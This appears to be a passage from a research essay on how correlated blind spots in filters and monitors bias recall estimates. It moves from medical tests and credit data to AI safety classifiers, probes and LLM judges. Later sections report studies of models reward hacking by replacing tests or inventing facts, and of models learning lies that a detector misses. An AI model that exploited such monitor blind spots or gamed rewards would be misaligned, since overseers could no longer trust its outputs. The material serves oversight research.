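Examining more patients did not help when few of them had low scores. In another version, 60% of patients had the examination, but hardly any of them were among the lowest scorers. In 98% of repetitions, doctors found no ill patients in the bottom fifth of scores, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When just 10% of patients had the examination but the selection was spread fairly evenly across scores, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

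If doctors find no missed cases among the negatives they check, the correction assumes there are none among the unchecked negatives either, so the corrected sensitivity is 100% whatever the true figure. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval doesn't help, because every resample also contains no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers suspect that no method of correction can solve this problem. They cite a study of a swab test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, doctors found no cancers among men under 60 with very low readings. Cronin and Vickers estimate that there were about 2,300 such men and, using a trial that gave men biopsies whatever their PSA level, that well over 100 of them had cancer.

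The correction is more stable when there are more missed cases. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, the corrected sensitivity was 65%. It would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

The team in the pump example couldn't have attempted any of this, because it checked none of the five transcripts its filter rejected and so had no rate to multiply.

### Sampling the negatives at random

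Cronin and Vickers suggest planning ahead to give the definitive examination to a random sample of people who test negative. They note that this would put healthy people through unnecessary and sometimes risky procedures. That objection mostly disappears when the examination consists of reading a file. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. A clinician reads a patient's chart to check whether the algorithm is right.

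In their design, clinicians read the charts of everyone the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. If a flagged patients are ill, and c of the m sampled charts from N unflagged patients show illness, then

estimated sensitivity = a / (a + c × N/m)

The calculation is the same as Begg and Greenes's and gives 80% on Alonzo's numbers. But here the researchers set the selection rate themselves, so they don't have to assume that selection depended only on the algorithm's result.

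Tang and colleagues simulated 162 scenarios 2,000 times each. Each simulation had 3,000 patients, of whom 5% to 20% were ill, and 150 to 400 unflagged charts were read. Pooling all the charts read, without adjusting for the different rates at which flagged and unflagged charts were sampled, overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.1. The true sensitivity was 80% or 90%, depending on the scenario, so the algorithm missed 10% or 20% of ill patients, and the average error in sensitivity was equivalent to most of those misses. Weighting by the known sampling rate cut that error to about half a point. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

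Those intervals were wide, however, averaging 23 percentage points for sensitivity. Tang and colleagues also tried the method on real breast cancer patients at Duke University's hospitals. Clinicians had read these patients' charts in full, so it was known whose cancer had come back. The algorithm's sensitivity was 63% for cancers that came back within three years. Estimates from random samples of 125 unflagged charts averaged 65.5%, but ranged from about 45% to 87%. They varied this much because, again, there were few missed cases. Based on the published rates, the algorithm missed about 40 recurrences among some 2,400 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 would contain two of them on average.

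Tang and colleagues tried to reduce the error by reading a first batch of charts at random and then concentrating on patients with higher risk scores. In simulations this reduced the error by about 4% when the scores were good at predicting the misses, but on the Duke data it gave no consistent gain. The random selection also has to be truly random. When they made ill patients slightly more likely to be picked for the second batch, with odds 1.2 times those of healthy patients, the estimates of sensitivity were too low and the intervals became less reliable.

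A random sample is informative even when it contains no missed cases. In Alonzo's example, a random sample of 83 of the 830 negatives would include none of the 20 ill people about one time in eight. The Begg–Greenes estimate of sensitivity would then be 100%. Tang and colleagues give an exact limit, which here allows up to 34 missed patients, so the sensitivity could be as low as 70%. If the doctors had picked the 83 by judgement, finding none would set no such limit. A team that sampled the transcripts its filter had discarded could do the same calculation if it had ground truth for the sample.

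### Loans and other selective labels

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant, and courts learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the established term "selective labels" for such data, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Most outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The default rate among borrowers was 16%, but if every applicant had received a loan, it could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

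Loan data from Kozodoi and colleagues show how poorly accepted applicants can represent all applicants. Of the 39,579 applicants whom the lender accepted in the usual way, 39% turned out to be bad risks, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random. In a simulation, a model tested only on accepted applicants seemed to let through 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was 21% on representative applicants.

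On the real loans, estimates of a model's AUC from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.12. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled rejected ones was no better, at 0.13. Including the rejected applicants and filling in their unknown outcomes many times, using prior estimates of how likely each was to default, cut the error to 0.01. Kozodoi and colleagues found that even poor prior estimates beat ignoring the rejected applicants. However, they tested this by adding random errors and uniform shifts to the prior estimates, whereas a blind spot would make those estimates wrong about one particular kind of applicant.

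Selection can also reinforce itself through retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom repay. Nothing in the data contradicts the model, so retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed, which can be arbitrarily far from the right one.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the outcomes of unselected cases if they find a variable that predicts the outcome but played no part in the selection. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two sets of credit data and found no usable one. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use every characteristic that predicts it. A filter that uses every sign of misbehaviour it can find in a transcript creates the same problem. To estimate what it missed, a team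 would need evidence the filter didn't have, such as the result of running the agent's code.

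## How often separate AI detectors miss the same cases

A team that cannot run the agent's code might instead filter with one model and monitor with another, ideally from a different developer. How much this helps depends on how often the two models miss the same positives. Engineers faced the same question long before language models, when they began building critical systems from several separately written programs.

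### Why separately built detectors fail together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, any two versions will both fail on one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, developed a model of how such versions come to fail together. Applied to detectors, the model starts from θ (theta), the chance that a detector built in a certain way will miss a particular positive. Two such detectors, built separately, both miss that positive with probability θ². Averaging over all positives gives

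P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every positive is equally hard, as it is for a simulated monitor whose errors are random. Any variation in difficulty makes joint misses more common than independence predicts.

In the example of 600 crude and 400 subtle positives, each detector misses 10% of the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones, or 30% overall. If their misses were independent, two detectors would both miss 9% of the positives. Instead they both miss 15%, because 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.15. The extra six percentage points are the variance in the miss rate across positives, and dividing 0.06 by 0.3 × 0.7 gives the φ of 0.29 found earlier. The ratio of actual to predicted shared misses grows as the team adds detectors. Nine detectors would all miss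 0.4% of the positives, about 200 times the rate expected under independence. If every detector is certain to miss some kind of positive, adding more detectors of the same sort will never catch it.

The model explains why failures overlap, but a team can't use it to work out by how much. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because the variance is hard to estimate in practice.

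In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two such programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the faults that the versions shared.

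They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight versions failed. Even if every version had failed on 1% of inputs, with independent failures the expected number of inputs on which eight failed would have been 0.0002 among the million. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone.

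In two earlier experiments, researchers counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a fault that both versions shared. A team that checks its filter against a similar monitor has the same problem.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. Each method then has its own θ, and

P(both miss) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

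Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that using diverse methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

In the pump example, the team could use a script that recomputes the report from the raw readings. The script would catch an odd rounding rule however innocent the agent's explanation sounded. But it would miss an overwritten raw reading, which a language model reading the transcript would easily detect. Suppose the script misses 40% of the crude falsifications and 15% of the subtle ones, again 30% overall. The script and the language model then both miss 6% of positives, less than the 9% expected from independent detectors, and φ is −0.14.

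In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) wrote that using separately designed versions of a program clearly makes a system somewhat more reliable, but that there was no agreement about how much. They also wrote that the assumption that the versions fail independently was "not tenable".

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly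 ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models agreed with each other more. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement rose by about two percentage points if both models came from the same company, and by 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by about seven points, a shared base architecture by eight and higher accuracy by five.

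These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't translate directly into missed positives, because a monitor can miss a positive in only one way. For monitors, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same case. Some of the agreement might also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same questions.

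In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its maximum possible value, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

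Both teams also studied what happens when one model grades another, which resembles scoring a monitor on data that a similar model filtered. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same ones. Goel and colleagues report a case in which a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

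Newer models still share mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and altered each question in various ways to see whether the answers changed. Across the variants, 60% of the wrong answers stayed the same or nearly the same, so a filter that accepts stable answers would keep most of the errors. Both models were stably wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about three and a half times the 45 expected if their errors were independent.

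Panels of several models are a common way to try to cancel out individual mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Between pairs of models, the average error correlation φ was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

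effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

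The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Rewording the prompt barely changed φ, but φ rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned before answering.

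Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may just reflect a convention that the models follow and most people don't. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to monitoring, finding rare bad items among many good ones. Language models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the comments written by six of the models, and about 7.5% of those were invalid. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each had missed 80% of them independently, all 14 would have missed only about 4% in common.

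Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 judges flagged it, instead of requiring a majority. This raised the share of invalid comments caught from 19% to 31%, but it also rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Rejecting every comment flagged by at least one judge would have caught 74% of the invalid comments, but it might have rejected up to 42% of the valid ones. No voting rule could catch the remaining 26% of invalid comments, because none of the judges flagged them.

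### Seven monitors and the requests a model answers

The most direct evidence on safety monitors comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026), which studies monitors that check users' requests before a model answers them. A model trained for safety already refuses many harmful requests, so a monitor is most useful on the harmful requests the model would answer. The study therefore measured recall separately on requests the model answers and requests it refuses.

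The researcher took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model prepare each in three wordings: indirect, direct and blunt. Two language models, one of which had also done most of the rewording, checked that the intent had stayed the same. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 requests and agreed in nearly every case. The researcher then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, the model the monitors were meant to protect, and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct one and 340 in the indirect one.

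Four of the seven monitors were text classifiers from different developers. Two were probes on Gemma's internal activity, and the last, Latent Guard, compared that activity with the average for known harmful and harmless requests. The researcher set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. All seven flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, while Gemma answered fewer of them. The table shows recall on the indirect versions.

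| Monitor | Reads | Recall on the 307 refused | Recall on the 340 answered | φ with Gemma's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's internal activity | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | Gemma's internal activity | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
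| Attention probe | Gemma's internal activity | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The last column gives φ between each monitor and Gemma's refusals, calculated by counting the refusals as another detector's verdicts and applying the earlier formula to the two recalls. The monitors that read Gemma's internal activity have the highest correlations, presumably because whatever makes Gemma treat a request as harmless also makes a classifier built on its representations do so. Combined recall hides this problem, since the attention probe catches 45% of all the indirect requests but only 22% of the ones Gemma would answer.

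The requests that Gemma answers might be milder than the ones it refuses. That could explain part of the gap within the indirect versions, although the text classifiers' pooled recall was lower on answered requests in every category of harm. A stronger comparison uses the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. For 86% of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful. The best monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of the 344 through to Gemma, and the worst, Llama Guard 3, let 321 through. When Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma, all four text classifiers again had lower recall on answered requests, though the gap nearly vanished for gpt-oss-safeguard on the indirect versions.

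The researcher also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard. They computed the average difference in the classifier's internal activity between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that difference while the classifier read an indirect request, leaving the text unchanged. The flag rate on answered requests rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference computed entirely from harmless requests raised the rate to 96%, so the classifier seems to have been reacting largely to tone. This was one intervention on one classifier, but it shows how a tendency shared by several detectors can create a blind spot.

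Combining monitors barely helped. When each monitor kept its own threshold and a request was blocked if either of two monitors flagged it, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the single monitor. But this pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. When the researcher made both thresholds stricter so that the pair flagged 1% of ordinary requests, it let through 163, more than the single monitor. None of the 21 possible pairs let through fewer than 153 under this rule. Averaging the two monitors' scores lowered the number to 133 for one pair. All seven monitors together, held to 1%, let through 184.

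The study's figures suggest that shared blind spots explain only part of this. At the stricter thresholds, the best pair would still have let through 149 requests if its misses had been independent, barely fewer than 153. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but usually only slightly more. The main loss in performance came from having to make each monitor stricter. The small excess of joint misses also fits the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which detectors fail more independently when cases vary less in difficulty. All 344 requests had already fooled Gemma, so they were probably all hard for the monitors too. Most of the correlation comes from the difference in difficulty between these requests and easier ones.

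Some monitors catch many more requests when they are allowed more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 10%, WildGuard let through only 39 of the 344 requests, while Llama Guard 3 still let through 272.

### Retraining a monitor on what it misses

Only 14 of the 647 original benchmark requests had the indirect wording that caused trouble, so training or testing a monitor on them would have involved very few such requests. To add more examples of this kind, the researcher trained Qwen3Guard on versions of 450 requests and used the other 197 for testing. The table gives recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect wording. The false-alarm columns cover harmless requests with indirect wording and harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as one about killing a computer process.

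| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming word | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests as found | 0.42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 0.98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 0.89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.55 |

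The training data for every retrained version also included ordinary harmless requests. When only the harmful requests came in all three wordings, recall rose to 0.98, but the classifier began to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of the resulting false alarms and left recall at 0.89. False alarms in the third column still rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

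A common remedy for such false alarms is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The researcher added 1,350 of these from an existing benchmark. False alarms on alarming words fell only to 8.3%, and recall on the 24 other test sets dropped back to its starting value of 0.44. When the researcher added the same examples to the harmful requests in their original form, recall on answered requests fell to 0.04. The added examples were mostly indirect in style, so the classifier learned to treat indirect requests as safe.

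A more careful version worked better. It added harmless requests containing alarming words, again in three wordings, and penalised the classifier for changing its original scores on harmless text. This halved false alarms on alarming words to 4.8% and kept recall on answered requests at 0.88, but recall on requests that use persuasion fell by 13 points.

A team that filtered its training data with the original Qwen3Guard could not have done any of this. At the 1% threshold, the classifier flagged only 40% of the indirect harmful requests, and about a quarter of those that Gemma answers, so the filter would have discarded most of the examples that made the retraining work. The researcher found the gap because Gemma's answers provided a second source of information about the requests, and the original benchmark labels showed that the requests were harmful.

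### What a different vendor, architecture or source of evidence adds

Using a different model as the filter helps much more than also choosing a different developer. Kohli's panel contained two pairs of models from the same developer, both with φ of about 0.44, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. If those figures held for a filter and a monitor that each have a recall of 0.7, using a different model from the same developer as the filter would raise the monitor's measured recall to 0.83, and using one from another developer would raise it to 0.82. An identical filter would raise it to 1.00. Two pairs are too few to estimate the effect of a shared developer reliably, and the models made these errors on pairs of sentences. But Kim and colleagues also found that sharing a developer made only a modest difference.

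Correlation varied far more between individual pairs of models than between vendors. Across Kohli's panel, φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both detectors again have a recall of 0.7, that range of φ would put measured recall between 0.75 and 0.88. A team would do better to measure the overlap between candidate models than to choose them by developer.

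The evidence on changing the architecture is also discouraging. After a preliminary analysis that included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the design behind most language models, Goel and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Both kinds of model graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already graded on the same criteria. When the first decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the second, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

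Some of that agreement may come from grading conventions, since most of the judges were harsher than the human raters. The Decider is also a retrained language model, so the two kinds of judge differ less than their outputs suggest. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch sent a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible thresholds. It did save money, because the decision models cost far less to run.

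Probes seem more promising because they read a network's internal activity and might pick up things that its text leaves out. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The researchers removed the text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions to misbehave or reasoning that mentioned it. The probes' AUROC (another name for the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5) then fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

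They also trained models to misbehave without ever describing the misbehavior. On these models, the probe for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and the probe for sandbagging scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. Although a probe works differently from a prompted language model, in these tests it depended largely on the same written clues. If a team used a text classifier as its filter and a probe as its monitor, both could easily miss the same cases of misbehavior that the model doesn't describe.

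Changing the evidence is the most promising option in theory, because it can make the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula negative, but none of these studies measured how much it lowers φ between a filter and a monitor. The reduction may be modest. Culture and PCR tests for whooping cough detect different things and still had a φ of 0.34, presumably because both do worse when a patient carries few bacteria.

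New evidence helps most when it makes the monitor's hard cases easy to detect. A privileged verifier is meant to do this by reading the instructions behind a transcript. The script that recomputes the pump report does it for subtle falsifications. If the script served as the filter, it would keep 360 of the 600 crude falsifications and 340 of the 400 subtle ones. The language model would then catch 460 of those 700, for a measured recall of 66%, slightly below its true recall of 70%. But the script would discard 240 crude falsifications in which the agent had altered the raw readings, so the team would need another way to find those.

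## What a model learns from data its monitor has filtered

The filter in the pump example leaves subtle falsifications in the agent's training data, and only experiments can settle whether the agent would learn from them. The most informative experiments so far use reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training examples and a monitor's verdicts affect which ones it learns from.

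Because the model writes the examples, its misbehaviour can drift towards whatever the monitor misses. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 90% of 600 crude positives and 40% of 400 subtle ones, or 70% overall. Dropping everything it flags leaves 60 crude positives and 240 subtle ones. If the model learns to misbehave in those proportions, four-fifths of its next misbehaviour will be subtle, and the monitor's recall on it will be 50%. Recall will fall to 42% after a second round and about 40% after a third, which is the monitor's recall on subtle positives alone. Its recall on the original 1,000 positives will still be 70%.

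A real model may not copy what is left so faithfully, and it may also learn from the honest examples around it.

### One toxicity classifier as filter and judge

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored training documents with Perspective API, a Google classifier that rates how toxic a text is. They removed the documents with high scores and trained language models on the rest. When they used the same classifier to score what those models wrote, the scores improved.

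Welbl and colleagues report that after strong measures against toxicity, human raters often judged texts that the classifier had rated highly toxic to be less so. This makes sense if the measures worked. Truly toxic text becomes rare, but the classifier still misreads some harmless text, so false alarms make up more of what it flags. If the classifier had a blind spot, we would expect the opposite disagreement, with people finding toxic text that it had missed.

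The result doesn't rule out a blind spot, because toxic text that the classifier missed would have low ratings, and this disagreement was about text with high ratings. Filtering also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, an effect that did not show up in the ratings.

### Screening compared with penalties

Wong and colleagues ran the closest test of what a model learns from the misbehaviour its monitor lets through. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the reward.

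| Task | What earns reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Passing the tests | Replace the tests with its own |
| Answering patients' questions | Agreeing with a physician, or half as much for agreeing with the patient's guess | Go along with a wrong guess |
| Writing short biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Invent facts |

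Each experiment used ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Most of the comparisons used the coding task. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in reward hacking, which usually meant that hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from other settings, and the other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. Before training, the probe classified 76% of coding responses correctly, with 51% recall, and the judge classified 86% correctly, with 67% recall. When the penalty for being flagged equaled the reward for a correct solution, most runs still ended in hacking.

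Screening with the probe prevented one harmful change that penalties caused. Penalties shifted the model's internal activity so that the probe scored the model's responses an average of 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it scored the same text when the original model read it. Screening caused no such shift, presumably because it removes flagged responses from the comparison, whereas a penalty trains the model to treat a flagged response as worse than a similar unflagged one.

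The model still learned to hack under screening, using hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. These were also the first hacks it learned under penalties, and its internal activity shifted only after hacking had become common. Screening with the judge brought no benefit. So a model can learn from the bad examples its monitor leaves in, at least when those examples earn a high reward. Examples in an ordinary training dataset earn no such reward, so a model might learn less from a few bad ones.

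Wong and colleagues tested whether the pattern of a monitor's errors matters, as well as their number. They simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. When used as penalties, the 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The models trained with them were also at least as good at solving the problems honestly.

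Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit. A hack earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor flags it, so hacks average 0.8 points under a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. An honest attempt averages about 1.25, because roughly 35% of attempts succeed and the monitor wrongly penalises one in ten. A real monitor with the same accuracy might miss one kind of hack every time, and that kind would earn the full 3.5. Expected reward can't fully explain the results, though. At 70% accuracy, hacking has the higher expected reward, 1.4 points to 0.65, yet that simulated monitor did no worse than the real ones.

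Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but also produced larger shifts in internal activity. In the most severe setting, with double weight and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers.

Wong and colleagues then tried a better design on the medical and biography tasks. For the probe, they combined screening with a lower threshold and easier training problems. On the medical task, this cut hacking by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. But at that threshold the probe had 75% recall and a 48% false-positive rate on a test set, so screening would discard about half of the honest responses. On the biographies, the improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points, while an improved judge cut it by 86. Screening made the probe's result there slightly worse.

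### How a lie detector's recall decides the outcome

A monitor can also influence training through the labels on the data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method in which a lie detector helps people choose between two answers. A cheap labeller, who can be fooled, handles most answers, and an expert reviews those the detector flags. A model trained on these choices could learn either to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses.

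The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. They used 5% of it to train a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and simulated labellers' choices on the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the formula that turned points into choices, the simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time.

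They then trained most of their models with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how they compare. They trained the others with DPO, which uses only the fixed pairs of answers. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, judged whether the trained models' answers were lies. The table shows three of these models. The third column follows from the detector's recall and the two percentages above.

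| Training method | Detector's recall | Labels that prefer the lie | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Even with the detector's recall at 57%, the labels favoured the truthful answer in most pairs. A model that copied this overall preference would usually have told the truth. The trained model instead lied 93% of the time, so it must have learned to distinguish lies that earned a reward from lies that did not. Almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, which makes this the clearest case of a model moving into a detector's blind spot.

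With GRPO, lying increased abruptly as recall fell. Models were mostly honest when recall was above 90%, but lied more than 85% of the time once it fell below roughly 70% to 75%. At high recall, the training data contains few undetected lies, so the reward model (a network that learns to predict the labels) may never learn to reward them. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic recalls, and their lying rate rose gradually as recall fell. They did not generate their own answers during training, so they had less opportunity to learn which lies the detector missed.

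Another safeguard was a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which was fairly honest. When the monitor's recall was about 70%, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When recall was about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector recall of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. They counted undetected lies at one fixed threshold for every experiment, not at the threshold used for labelling, so the 14% can't be compared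 directly with the 1% of lies that the labelling detector misses.

The trend was reliable only at recalls of 80% or more. At lower recall, larger reward models were better at learning to prefer undetected lies. The larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which seems to have outweighed this. In most of the experiments, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of similar size.

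A cheaper version removes the expert and gives every flagged answer a low reward, whether or not it is a lie. It worked about as well, with 10% to 20% undetected lies once recall reached 90%. This version resembles filtering more closely because the detector alone determines which answers are penalized.

High recall is much harder to achieve when the detector was trained on different data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at 90% recall, a detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A developer who wants fewer false alarms has to accept lower recall, which may fall in the range where Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie.

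### Whether held-out monitors stay informative

Cundy and Gleave recommend checking the trained model with a monitor that was not used in the labelling. This helps only if that monitor does not fail on the same cases as the one used in training.

In the coding task, Wong and colleagues tested three monitors that had never rewarded or penalized the model during training. These monitors judged responses from the first three runs in which Qwen3 235B had supplied the penalties. Accuracy fell by 43% for Qwen3 235B, 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. Three runs give imprecise estimates, and the intervals for the held-out monitors range from roughly 12% to 51%, but the loss is hard to dismiss. It also fits the earlier evidence that judges from different developers make correlated errors.

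The judges' scores before training did not predict how much accuracy they would lose during it. All four had done similarly well on a fixed set of responses, but when each supplied the penalties in its own runs, the more capable judges tended to lose less. The models they trained also solved more problems honestly (19.4% with GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B).

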